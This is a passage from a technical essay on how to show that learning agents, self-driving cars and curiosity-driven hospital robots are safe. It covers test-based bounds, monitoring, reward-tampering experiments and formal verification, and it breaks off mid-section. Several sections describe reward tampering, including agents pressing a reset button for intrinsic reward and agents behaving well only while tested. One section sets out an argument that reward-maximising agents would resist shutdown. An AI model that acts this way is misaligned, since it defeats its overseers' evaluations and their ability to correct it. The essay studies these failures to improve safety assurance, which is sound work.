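Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of trying to establish a machine's safety by operating it. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

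Waymo, the robotaxi company, has almost reached the smaller figure. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. If nobody had died, this record would give a bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate.

However, *Data*, a news report on tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo car, falling, and being hit by an oncoming car. If this crash counts as a failure and is the only one, the bound rises to about 1.75. Clubic reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to treat fatal crashes separately in its statistics.

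The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Under the zero-failure formula, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock use. Clubic cites a study of 50 million Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The study found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In Austin, however, their overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', so a good average across cities does not guarantee a good result in each one.

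### Four assumptions

The zero-failure bound holds only if the system does not change, the trials are independent, the tests represent the contexts of use, and the testers notice every failure.

Self-driving cars already have trouble meeting the requirement that the system stay fixed. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's observation that the RAND argument assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. Zhao and colleagues analysed 51 months of Waymo's road tests, during which the company kept updating its software. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure probability varies over time needs even more testing, because testers have to estimate the probability separately for each point in the mission.

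A robot that keeps learning from a novelty reward can become more dangerous after testing. Suppose it has no chance of causing an accident for 299 nights, while exploring the corridors and storerooms still earns it reward. On the 300th night it opens the drug cupboard, and doing so has a 10% chance of injuring someone. The clean record gives an upper bound of 1% on the nightly risk of an accident, but the risk on the 300th night is ten times that.

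The 299 nights are also not independent, because the robot's visit counts carry over from each night to the next. Strictly speaking, they form a single trial that lasted 299 nights. Similarly, if accidents depend mainly on a ward's layout, a hundred shifts on each of three wards amount to something closer to three trials than 300. With three accident-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability of an accident is 63%.

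Testers can repair both problems by treating a robot's whole working life as one trial. They would start 299 copies from the same initial state, place each in a hospital chosen at random, and let it learn for 500 nights. If none of them causes an accident, a further copy has at most a 1% chance of causing one in its first 500 nights, at 95% confidence. This works even though every copy changes, because the learning procedure stays the same. But the test takes 149,500 robot-nights and provides no bound for night 501. To show that the average risk is at most one in a million per night, the testers would need about 6,000 such trials, or 3 million nights again.

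Representative tests are hard to arrange for any software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knows how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Representative tests are even harder to arrange for a curious robot because its choices partly determine which contexts it meets. If testers lock the storerooms to keep the trial orderly, they remove contexts that the robot would seek out later. A test is less representative still if an agent recognises it and behaves well only while it lasts. This is a practical concern now that METR has linked the attack on Hugging Face to the agents' effort to learn how their test worked.

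The bound also assumes that testers notice every accident. If they notice only half, the chance of a recorded accident on each shift is p/2, and the bound doubles to 6/n. A curious robot is likely to cause kinds of harm that nobody is watching for. When the robot arm studied by Groth and colleagues began to take objects out of its workspace, a tester who logged only collisions would have recorded no accidents.

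In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that a log that doesn't distinguish between types of failure can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Their example is a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car may proceed or must brake. Its log contains 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed hazards. A coarser log would show four failures without their types. Salako and Muhammad also concede that successive decisions may depend on one another, so that independence is "only approximate, at best".

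Interventions also make a record without accidents harder to interpret. If the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether braking was necessary. The same is true when a nurse pulls a robot back from a stairwell. If the hospital logs the shift as accident-free, the record may not show that the robot would have caused an accident without the nurse.

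Collecting good data is still a problem, even with large fleets. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey warns that the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

### Correcting for changed contexts

If testers know how far the contexts of use differ from the test contexts, they can correct the bound. Let P(x) be the share of test trials that take place in context x, and Q(x) the share of trials in use that do. Let f(x) be the chance of failure in that context. The overall failure probability is Σ P(x) f(x) in testing and Σ Q(x) f(x) in use, so the difference is

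Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x)

Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the robot always fails in contexts that are more common in use than in testing, and never fails elsewhere. The sum then equals the total variation distance between P and Q:

d = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

The factor of one half is there because both sets of shares add up to 1. Any excess in some contexts matches a shortfall in others, and the sum of absolute differences counts both. If p is the failure probability in testing, the result is

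failure probability in use ≤ p + d

Suppose testers have tried a robot on three wards. In use, it spends 95% of its shifts on those wards, in the same proportions as in testing, and 5% on a fourth, so d = 0.05. After 299 clean test shifts, the bound is 1% + 5% = 6%. After 3 million, it would be 5.0001%, so further testing on the old wards hardly helps. For a bound of one in a million, the robot would have to spend less than one shift in a million in new contexts.

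If the robot works only on the fourth ward, d = 1 and the bound is p + 1. Every probability satisfies that bound, so the test record rules out nothing.

The value of d depends on what counts as the same context. If a context includes the whole history, then one long test of a visit-counting robot, as in the ten-room example, shares no contexts with later use, so d = 1 even if the building stays the same.

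Testers can make d smaller by grouping contexts, for example by treating all nights on a ward as alike. This is reasonable if the robot's chance of failure is similar throughout the group, as it may be for a frozen policy without memory. For a robot that still has a novelty reward, grouping assumes this similarity when it is the main thing in doubt.

The correction is also very pessimistic, because it allows for the possibility that the agent will fail in every new context. To get a lower figure, a tester has to assume something about how the new contexts resemble the old ones.

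### Assuming that nearby contexts are alike

One such assumption is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the context produces only a small change in the outcome. Suppose a robot passes a hospital bed and never comes closer than 50 centimetres to the patient. If moving the bed by 1 centimetre changes that distance by at most 2 centimetres, the robot can't touch the patient for any bed position within 25 centimetres of the tested one. Testing bed positions 50 centimetres apart would then cover a 20-metre corridor in 40 runs, provided the robot kept the same clearance in each.

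The number of runs needed grows quickly as more things vary. If six quantities vary independently, such as the positions of a bed, a trolley and a visitor, and each can take 40 values, the tester would need about 4 billion runs to cover every combination.

The smoothness assumption is also doubtful. Littlewood and Strigini reject continuity assumptions for software because software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not when some measurable stress becomes too great. A bridge that survives a ten-tonne lorry will survive a five-tonne one, but a program that handles the inputs 10 and 12 may still crash on 11.

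The decision rule of a greedy robot with a count bonus produces abrupt changes in behaviour. One more visit to a room lowers that room's reward only slightly, but this can be enough to send the robot to an unopened door instead. Tests alone cannot establish a limit on how fast outcomes change, because a sudden jump may lie between two tested points.

### Searching for failures

Most random tests are easy cases. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, looked for difficult ones by training a neural network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely an agent is to fail. A reliable agent fails too rarely to provide enough training data, so they trained the network on records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Their search draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the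 agent fails.

They tried the method in two simulators, with five agents in each. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing. The table shows the expected number of runs needed to find one failure for the median agent.

| Simulator | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
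| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The humanoid agents trained for about 300,000 runs. Randomly testing the median agent for that many runs would find no failure about 6.5% of the time, and evaluations are usually much shorter than training. Random testing took an expected 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, while the guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

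Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that replays the starting conditions of past training failures. It often beat random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found no failures. An agent may learn to handle the cases it failed on and still have other weaknesses.

A search that finds a failure does not by itself show how common failures are. To estimate that, a tester can oversample difficult cases and then correct for having done so, a method called importance sampling. Each failure counts with the weight

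w(x) = (share of context x in use)/(share of context x in the tests)

Suppose a patient lies on the floor on 1% of nights, and the testers stage this in half of their 1,000 trials. Each staged trial has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the robot fails in five trials, all of them staged, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02/1,000, or one failure in 10,000 nights. In 1,000 ordinary trials, the testers would probably have seen no failures.

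With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving runs to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. They also compared 50 humanoid policies from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36, while the guided method picked out a policy more than three times as robust.

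As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, the method works only if weaker agents fail in ways related to those of the final agent. This is plausible for an agent gradually getting better at standing up, but less so for a curious agent, whose interests shift as it learns. For instance, a predictor trained on early versions of Groth and colleagues' robot arm would probably have had few examples of the arm removing objects. Calculating the weights also requires knowing how often each context occurs in use, and a curious robot may change that frequency.

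Adaptive stress testing uses a second reinforcement learning agent to search for failures. This agent controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor errors or a patient's movements, and earns reward for causing a failure through events that are as likely as possible. For example, it earns more for a collision caused by two independent events with a 10% chance each, which have a combined probability of 1%, than for a collision caused by a single event with a 0.1% chance.

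Such a search gives engineers concrete accidents to study and prevent. A search that finds none doesn't bound the failure probability, because the search may have been too weak or the simulator may have left out the hazard. Salako and Muhammad report that researchers have applied importance sampling to complete self-driving systems, but note that such methods typically need detailed failure data, fully specified prior beliefs or a validated simulation model.

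### Extrapolating to rare failures

Testers can also project a trend from common failures to rare ones. Reliability growth models do this for software that engineers repair after each failure. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the standard for aircraft. According to the line, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

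Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each repair tends to improve the program less than the one before. In their data on a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it may be. When a robot learns on the job, each night's learning is likewise a change to its program, and no engineer has reviewed it.

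Testers can also estimate the risk of a collision from the trend in near misses. Suppose a robot comes within 40 centimetres of a patient on one night in 10, within 30 centimetres on one night in 100, and within 20 centimetres on one night in 1,000. If the frequency keeps falling tenfold for every 10 centimetres, the robot will touch a patient on about one night in 100,000. A tester could collect these data in a few years with one robot, or in a few weeks with a fleet, without waiting for a collision.

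The projection assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the near misses. That may be true of a robot that steers imprecisely. The assumption fails if the robot discovers that touching a patient produces an unfamiliar response and starts touching patients on purpose, because its earlier careful driving was a different pattern of behaviour.

### Bounds for new environments

Developers who choose a policy because it did well in testing need a weaker bound than the one above. Suppose they test 1,000 policies, each of which fails 1% of the time. About 50 of them will complete 299 clean runs by luck, and the developers may pick one of these. To allow for k candidates, they can require that the chance of any bad policy passing is at most 5%:

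k · (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20k)/n

With one candidate, the bound is again 3/n. With 1,000 it is 9.9/n, so a bound of 1% requires 986 clean runs. If each run uses a newly drawn environment, such as a randomly generated ward, the bound applies to unseen environments from the same generator, which makes it a generalisation bound.

Training a neural network amounts to choosing among an enormous number of candidates. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the formula would demand about 2.2 billion clean environments for a bound of 1%. So-called PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this count. The developer fixes a probability distribution over policies before training, and training produces a new distribution from which the robot draws its policy. With 95% confidence, the average failure probability is then at most

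F + √((K + ln(2√n/0.05))/(2n))

where F is the average failure rate in the n training environments and K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the original one. If K = 50 and the robot never fails in 5,000 environments, the bound is 7.6%.

A developer with enough spare environments may do better with the simpler method of setting aside 299 of them and testing the finished policy there once. If all 299 runs are clean, the bound is 1%, whatever the size of the network. PAC-Bayes bounds are useful mainly when the developer has too few environments to spare any from training.

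A generalisation bound applies only if the new environments come from the same source as the old ones. In the CoinRun experiment, it would have covered new levels with the coin at the far right, but not the levels where researchers had moved the coin. It also does not cover a curious robot that leaves its ward for a part of the building that the generator never produced, or one whose policy keeps changing after the test.

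### Monitoring as data arrive

The zero-failure bound assumes that testers choose the number of runs in advance. If they restart the count after each failure and stop at the first clean series of 299, any robot with some chance of a clean series will eventually pass. A robot that fails 1% of the time passes a single series about 5% of the time, so it will more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts.

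Testers who want to look at the results after every shift can use a method based on betting. Suppose they want to refute the claim that the robot has at least a 1% chance of an accident on every shift. They start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.005 after each clean shift, and multiply it by 0.505 after each accident. If the chance of an accident is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1

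and if the chance is higher, the average is below 1. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The testers can therefore stop as soon as it does and reject the claim with 95% confidence. This takes 601 clean shifts, about twice as many as before, but one accident no longer forces them to start again. After one accident, they need 738 clean shifts in total.

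This test record establishes that the chance of an accident is below 1% per shift if the robot does not change. If the robot keeps learning, the record rules out only a chance of at least 1% on every shift. The chance may have been close to zero for the first 600 shifts and be 10% now.

The same method can raise an alarm after release. Suppose a certificate puts the chance of injury at no more than 0.1% per shift. The hospital keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 9.991 after a shift with an injury and by 0.991 after a clean shift, and withdraws the robot if the score reaches 20. Two injuries in the first 100 shifts would bring the score to about 41. With these multipliers, a single injury can never trigger the alarm. Monitoring near misses could trigger it earlier if near misses do precede injuries.

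Recent research on self-driving cars combines monitoring with gradual release. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a developer limits the risk at first and uses each period of safe operation to support cautious predictions about a limited period ahead. In other work they describe, researchers carry a safety record over from one software version to the next, assuming the change was an improvement.

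A hospital could release a curious robot in stages, first on one ward for a week and then on two. If the robot still learns from a novelty reward, it has less to gain from the first ward after each week without an accident there. The hospital would have to predict the robot's behaviour on the second ward from a period when the first ward was still new to it.

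## What inspecting the reward and the policy adds

Staged release and longer tests both rely on an agent's past behaviour to predict its future behaviour. An inspector can also read the reward function or analyse the trained policy, and may find a danger that no test has triggered.

### A reset button that the search never saw

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a computer search to find an intrinsic reward that helps agents learn. The agents lived in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward gave them four needs, tied to four events: seeing a new view, picking an object up, dropping one, and changing the state of a door or box. A need h lies between 0 and 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. It may grow a little at each step, and it falls when its event occurs. The needs add up to a drive

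V(h) = Σ wₖ hₖ²

and the intrinsic reward is the amount by which the drive falls in one step:

r = V(h before) − V(h after)

The search set the weights wₖ, between −1 and 1, as well as how fast each need grows and how much relief each event brings. It tried 240 candidates on two training tasks, half drawn at random and half proposed by an evolutionary method that builds on earlier results. The best candidate from the evolutionary method had weights of 0.554 for views, 0.632 for pickups, 0.966 for drops and 0.406 for doors and boxes. Under this reward, the first pickup of an episode lowers the need for pickups from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.25 = 0.158. Later pickups in the same episode give no reward, because only the need for new views grows back.

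Metoyer then trained 20 agents per reward on a task that the search had not used, in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The score, also called the learning-curve area, is the average success rate over all of training, from 0 to 1. An agent counts as solving the task if its success rate averaged at least 90% at the end of training.

| Reward added to the task reward | Mean area | Agents that solved the task |
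|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary winner | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Random-search winner | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The reward that won the evolutionary search beat the random-search winner, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone, and Metoyer had preregistered all three comparisons. The hand-designed reward did better still, but its designer had specified which key and door events mattered on this task.

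A tester who stopped there would have seen the reward carry over to a new task. Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey, one of the training tasks, with one change. An action that had previously done nothing now set all four needs to zero, without any penalty. The mean area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 agents solved the task, down from all 20. Agents with no intrinsic reward had reached 0.286 on DoorKey, though with different random seeds, so the drive was probably worse than no intrinsic reward when this action was available.

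The reward formula had given a warning. Pressing the button at the first step removes the whole starting drive, so it pays

P₀ = Σ wₖ · 0.5² = 0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.64

If the search had settled on mostly negative weights, P₀ would have been negative and the first press would have reduced the agent's reward. Before the search began, Metoyer predicted in a public repository that learning would collapse if P₀ was positive. No agent had yet trained with this reward and the button.

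The sign of P₀ shows that pressing the button is rewarded, but not that pressing will displace the task. On a typical DoorKey layout, the shortest solution takes 17 steps. An agent that pressed once and then walked to the goal would earn 0.64 for the press and about 0.97 for the task, or 1.6 in all, while an episode without success cannot earn more than 0.64. The best policy therefore still solves the task. Metoyer predicted a collapse because an earlier experiment had produced one. The rule has also been tested only once. The random-search winner's weights give a P₀ of about 0.18, so the rule implies a collapse there too, but Metoyer gave the button only to agents using the evolutionary winner's weights.

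The agents did not press the button compulsively. Late in training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, compared with the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among their seven actions. Their behaviour stayed close to random, yet they collected an average of 0.637 of the possible 0.640 in intrinsic reward per episode. The experiment shows a failure to learn in a small grid world, with one reward and one configuration of one learning algorithm. It comes from a single-author preprint, and nothing in it corresponds to physical harm.

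### The earlier study

An experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) prompted the rule. It used a hand-designed reward of the same form with three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, each with a weight of 1. The agent can earn at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 from them per episode. Limiting what the agent could gain by abusing the reward did not make it safe. With a free reset action, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

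After the experiments, Metoyer checked whether the agents' behaviour was what would earn the most reward. On each of 200 DoorKey layouts, a route that used the button once or twice and then solved the task earned at least 1.46 in discounted reward. The trained agents earned about 0.7, so they had learned badly by the standard of their own reward. Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent acting at random already presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode. This collects nearly all the available intrinsic reward, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has little influence on what the agent learns.

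Penalizing each press solved the problem. In one setting, 1 of 20 agents solved the task with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at 0.1.

The formula's predictions about another habit failed more thoroughly. Some agents without the button learned to drop a key and pick it up again for repeated relief. Metoyer derived an index of the incentive to do this from the growth rate of the needs, the discount factor and the bonus weight, but seven of the nine predictions made with it about how many agents would learn the habit were wrong. For example, lowering the discount factor to 0.95 should have left at most 2 of 10 agents with the habit, but 7 had it, as many as before.

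The formula revealed an incentive that good performance on a new task had not, but it predicted poorly how strongly a learning algorithm would respond to that incentive. An inspector who finds a positive P₀ has a reason to build a test with a reset button. Metoyer similarly recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used to select a reward.

### Diagrams of incentives

Pressing the button is a case of reward tampering, which means obtaining reward by changing the reward process or its inputs instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the program that computes the reward, from tampering with its input, such as a self-driving car exploiting a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its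 destination. Pressing Metoyer's button is the second kind, because it changes the needs that the formula uses but not the formula itself.

Inspectors can look for such opportunities with a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a square for each decision the agent makes, a diamond for each quantity it tries to maximise, and a circle for everything else that matters. Solid arrows show what influences what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a simple test for diagrams with one decision. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable X by way of its decision only if the arrows lead

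decision → X → reward

One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer affect the reward, so the system would have no incentive to change them.

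For a cleaning robot with a count bonus, the arrows run from its action to its record of visits and from that record to the bonus. If the robot could erase its count for a corridor it has driven down thousands of times, the bonus for the next trip would be 1 again instead of about 0.01. Metoyer notes that a novelty reward with a memory the agent can reset has yet to be tested.

The robot can also change its record legitimately, by entering new rooms, and this produces the same arrows. The diagram therefore cannot distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how strong an incentive is. A path shows only that an incentive is possible. A missing path is more useful because it rules the incentive out, provided that the diagram is correct. If the software has an unknown bug, the diagram would omit any path that the bug creates.

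Designers can remove some paths on purpose. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. The reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first, but visiting the user corrects it. The agent can also step on certain tiles to change what the function rewards. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

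One remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a future change to the function. But if the agent takes into account that its later self will follow the changed function, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though no change were coming, it has no reason to avoid or seek one, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

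The guarantee for the second design requires that the stored reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward for a state depend on that state alone. A novelty reward meets the second condition only if the visit record counts as part of the state, which makes the record an input that the agent may be able to tamper with. Everitt and colleagues leave goals that arise from intrinsic objectives to future work.

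Shortening the agent's horizon removes other paths. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that optimises each action for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The paper uses the arrow test to prove that such an agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards, while an ordinary agent has one over all of them. A robot trained this way would have no incentive to prop a door open today to find novelty tomorrow. The method alone would not remove the incentive to press Metoyer's button, which gives its reward immediately, unless the overseer disapproved of pressing it.

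How much tampering matters depends on how much reward it can yield. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is rational for a capable agent that seriously tries to maximise reward. Such an agent would also want to stop people from switching it off, so that it could keep receiving reward indefinitely. The argument is stronger when tampering can keep supplying reward than when the reward has a low cap, as in Metoyer's grid worlds, where the best policy is to press the button once or twice and then do the task. But the argument concerns ideal maximisers, and Metoyer's agents failed in a way that no ideal maximiser would. An agent without an incentive to tamper may still start tampering by chance while learning, or keep doing it out of habit after training.

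### Proofs about a frozen policy

If a designer freezes the policy, an inspector can try to prove that the agent never causes a particular kind of harm, without considering what motivates it. Such a proof would cover every case in a defined range, including cases nobody tested.

Reachability analysis starts from the policy's parameters, equations for how the environment responds, a set of starting states and a set of forbidden states. It calculates a region guaranteed to contain every state the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these regions contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

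Suppose a robot should stay near the centre line of a corridor whose walls are 1.2 metres away on either side. If it is x metres off the line, its policy steers it back by half that distance, while the uneven floor pushes it by up to 0.1 metres either way. Its next position is

x′ = x − 0.5x + push

A robot that starts within 1 metre of the line is within 0.6 metres after one step and within 0.4 after two, so it never touches a wall. A cruder analysis would bound the position and the steering separately. It would allow for a robot that is 1 metre to the right and steers another half metre to the right, which this policy never does, and would give a bound of 1.6 metres. That bound is correct, but it can't rule out a collision because the walls are within it. Such a result leaves safety unproved but doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

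Much of the research on these tools is about keeping the regions tight without making the calculation too slow. *POLAR-Express* (2023) compares how well tools check whether a system reaches a target set from every allowed starting state within a given number of control steps, such as 50 for an adaptive cruise control. The neural networks are small. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) uses examples from a 2022 competition, where one controller has three layers of 20 units and another has two layers of 256.

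The 2025 edition of that competition shows what the method can now handle. Its suite has 12 problems with nine systems. One of the largest systems is an aeroplane whose state consists of 12 numbers, whereas a black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 10,000. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that its tool, CLIPPER, solved the aeroplane problem, that one leading tool could not solve it, and that another took four to six times as long as CLIPPER.

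The guarantee depends on how accurate the environment model is. *Closing the Loop* replaces continuous motion with a series of small time steps, and notes that the two versions of a system behave differently, so a proof about one needs a further argument to cover the other. In a hospital, somebody would have to write equations for beds, trolleys and people, and those equations may not cover a visitor who runs.

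A curious robot could also leave the modelled area. If the inspector adds the doorway to the fourth ward to the forbidden set, a successful proof shows that the robot never goes through it, which a test record cannot show. The certificate's condition that the robot stays on its three wards then follows from the analysis of the policy, as long as the model of those wards is right.

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps, but a barrier certificate can cover all future time. The inspector looks for a function B that is at most zero in every starting state and above zero in every forbidden one, then proves that no step takes B from zero or below to above zero. In the corridor, B(x) = x² − 1 works. It is at most zero within 1 metre of the line and equals 0.44 at the walls, and a robot within 1 metre of the line is always within 0.6 metres of it one step later.

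A variant for random disturbances comes closer to the form of a safety certificate. Suppose that B is never negative, does not rise on average from one step to the next, starts at 0.001 or less, and is at least 1 in every forbidden state. Ville's inequality, the theorem behind the betting scores for monitoring test results, then implies that the system has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching a forbidden state. The inspector still needs a model of the environment, which must now include the probabilities of the disturbances, and failing to find a suitable B does not show that the system is unsafe. Checking the conditions over all states also becomes harder with every quantity added to the state.

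The third approach replaces the network with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, trained to imitate the network's choices. One branch might make the robot stop if a person is within 1 metre. The inspector checks the tree against a model of the environment, and the hospital then runs the tree. The guarantee covers only the tree, even if it agrees with the network 99.9% of the time, because the two could disagree at the stairwell. In 2018 demonstrations, a method called VIPER produced trees proven never to lose a toy version of Pong and others proven to keep a pole balanced on a cart. Both tasks are much simpler than working in a hospital ward, and a tree small enough to check may perform worse than the network it imitates.

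All three methods are harder to apply if the policy has a memory, because the memory is part of the state. If a robot tracks its visits to ten rooms, the state has ten more numbers, almost as many as describe the whole aeroplane. If the policy also keeps learning, its parameters become part of the state too, and even a small network has thousands.

In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) thought it unrealistic to expect every part of an autonomous system ever to be verified, because the effort typically grows exponentially with the system's size. They had more hope for designs that monitor the system while it runs, such as shields. The tools have improved since 2018, but one of the largest problems in the 2025 suite is an aeroplane described by 12 numbers, which suggests that these problems are still much simpler than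 a hospital robot.

### The objection from undecidability

Some sceptics use Rice's theorem to argue that proofs of safety are impossible in principle. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose a checker could determine, for any control program, whether a robot running it will ever open the drug cupboard. For any given calculation, we can write a control program that first carries out the calculation and then opens the cupboard. The robot opens the cupboard exactly if the calculation ends, so the checker could determine whether any given calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so no such checker can exist.

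The theorem rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, comparing the two rewards proves that the greedy robot with ten rooms, an unopened door and a bonus weight of 0.5 will never open the door. Watching the robot could not prove this, no matter how long we watched.

A checker may also leave some cases undecided. If it approves only the programs it can prove safe, it will reject some harmless ones. This fits the principle that a system counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. Developers can respond by building systems that are easy to check.

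For a frozen policy that runs for a limited time on a computer with limited memory, the question is decidable in principle if the environment model is also finite, because an inspector could try every case. But a state of 12 numbers with 32 bits each has 2^384 possible values, a figure with 116 digits, so trying them all would take too much computation. Better methods can reduce the amount needed.

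The objection is strongest for agents that can write and run any program with no limit on time or memory, because no general checker exists for these. A curiosity drive that rewards the agent for trying programs unlike any it has run before makes the problem worse, since those programs may fall outside the restricted class the inspector could analyse.

### Looking inside the network

The reward function shows what training encouraged, but a trained network may have learned a different goal, as the agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun did. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network computes by studying the numbers its units pass to one another. For a learned drive, an inspector would want to know whether the network represents novelty and whether that representation affects what the network does.

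A common tool for the first question is a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the network's internal signals. Suppose a probe correctly predicts, in 95% of cases, whether the robot has visited a room before. The network must then contain information about past visits, but this doesn't prove that the robot is curious, because a robot without curiosity also needs to know which rooms it has already cleaned.

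Answering the second question requires an intervention. The inspector changes the internal signal so that an unvisited room registers as visited, without changing the camera image. If the robot then stops turning towards unopened doors, the signal plays a part in causing that behaviour. This is better evidence than watching the robot, because in ordinary operation an unopened door differs from an opened one in many ways at once. Even so, the robot may turn towards new rooms because they are usually dirty. To separate curiosity from instrumental information-seeking, the inspector would also have to vary how useful the room is, as in the behavioural tests with useless information.

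Some networks also estimate future reward, and an inspector could feed them images of unopened doors and see whether the estimate goes up. This test alone could mislead, because in CoinRun the part of the network that estimated reward had learned a different goal from the part that chose actions.

It is much harder to show that a network has no curiosity drive. A probe may find nothing because the network represents novelty in a form the inspector did not look for, or uses it only in situations the inspector did not try. An inspector who has recorded the internal signals only on three familiar wards also has the same gap in the evidence as a tester who has watched the robot only there. A reachability proof avoids this gap by covering every input in its range, but it needs a precise description of the forbidden states, and nobody has such a description for "wants to see something new".

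Findings of this kind may also stop holding when the agent is updated. Everitt and colleagues describe a model that is 90% confident that the world is in the first of two states. One version of the model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so anything that still read the numbers the old way after an update would get the answer backwards. Everitt and colleagues raise the problem for reward functions that take an agent's beliefs as input, but a probe that reads a robot's novelty signal could fail in the same way. If the robot keeps learning overnight, an inspector cannot assume that the probe still works the next day.

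## Limiting exploration while the agent acts

A locked door restricts a robot regardless of what it has learned, and designers can build comparable limits in software. A safety certificate can then be based on the limit, without anyone having to trust the robot's intrinsic motivation. Such a limit still depends on some prior knowledge, such as a model of the robot's surroundings, a place known to be safe or a way to recognise harm.

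### Budgets for expected harm

In a constrained Markov decision process, the environment returns a cost c at each step as well as a reward r, and the designer sets a budget d. The agent's problem is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

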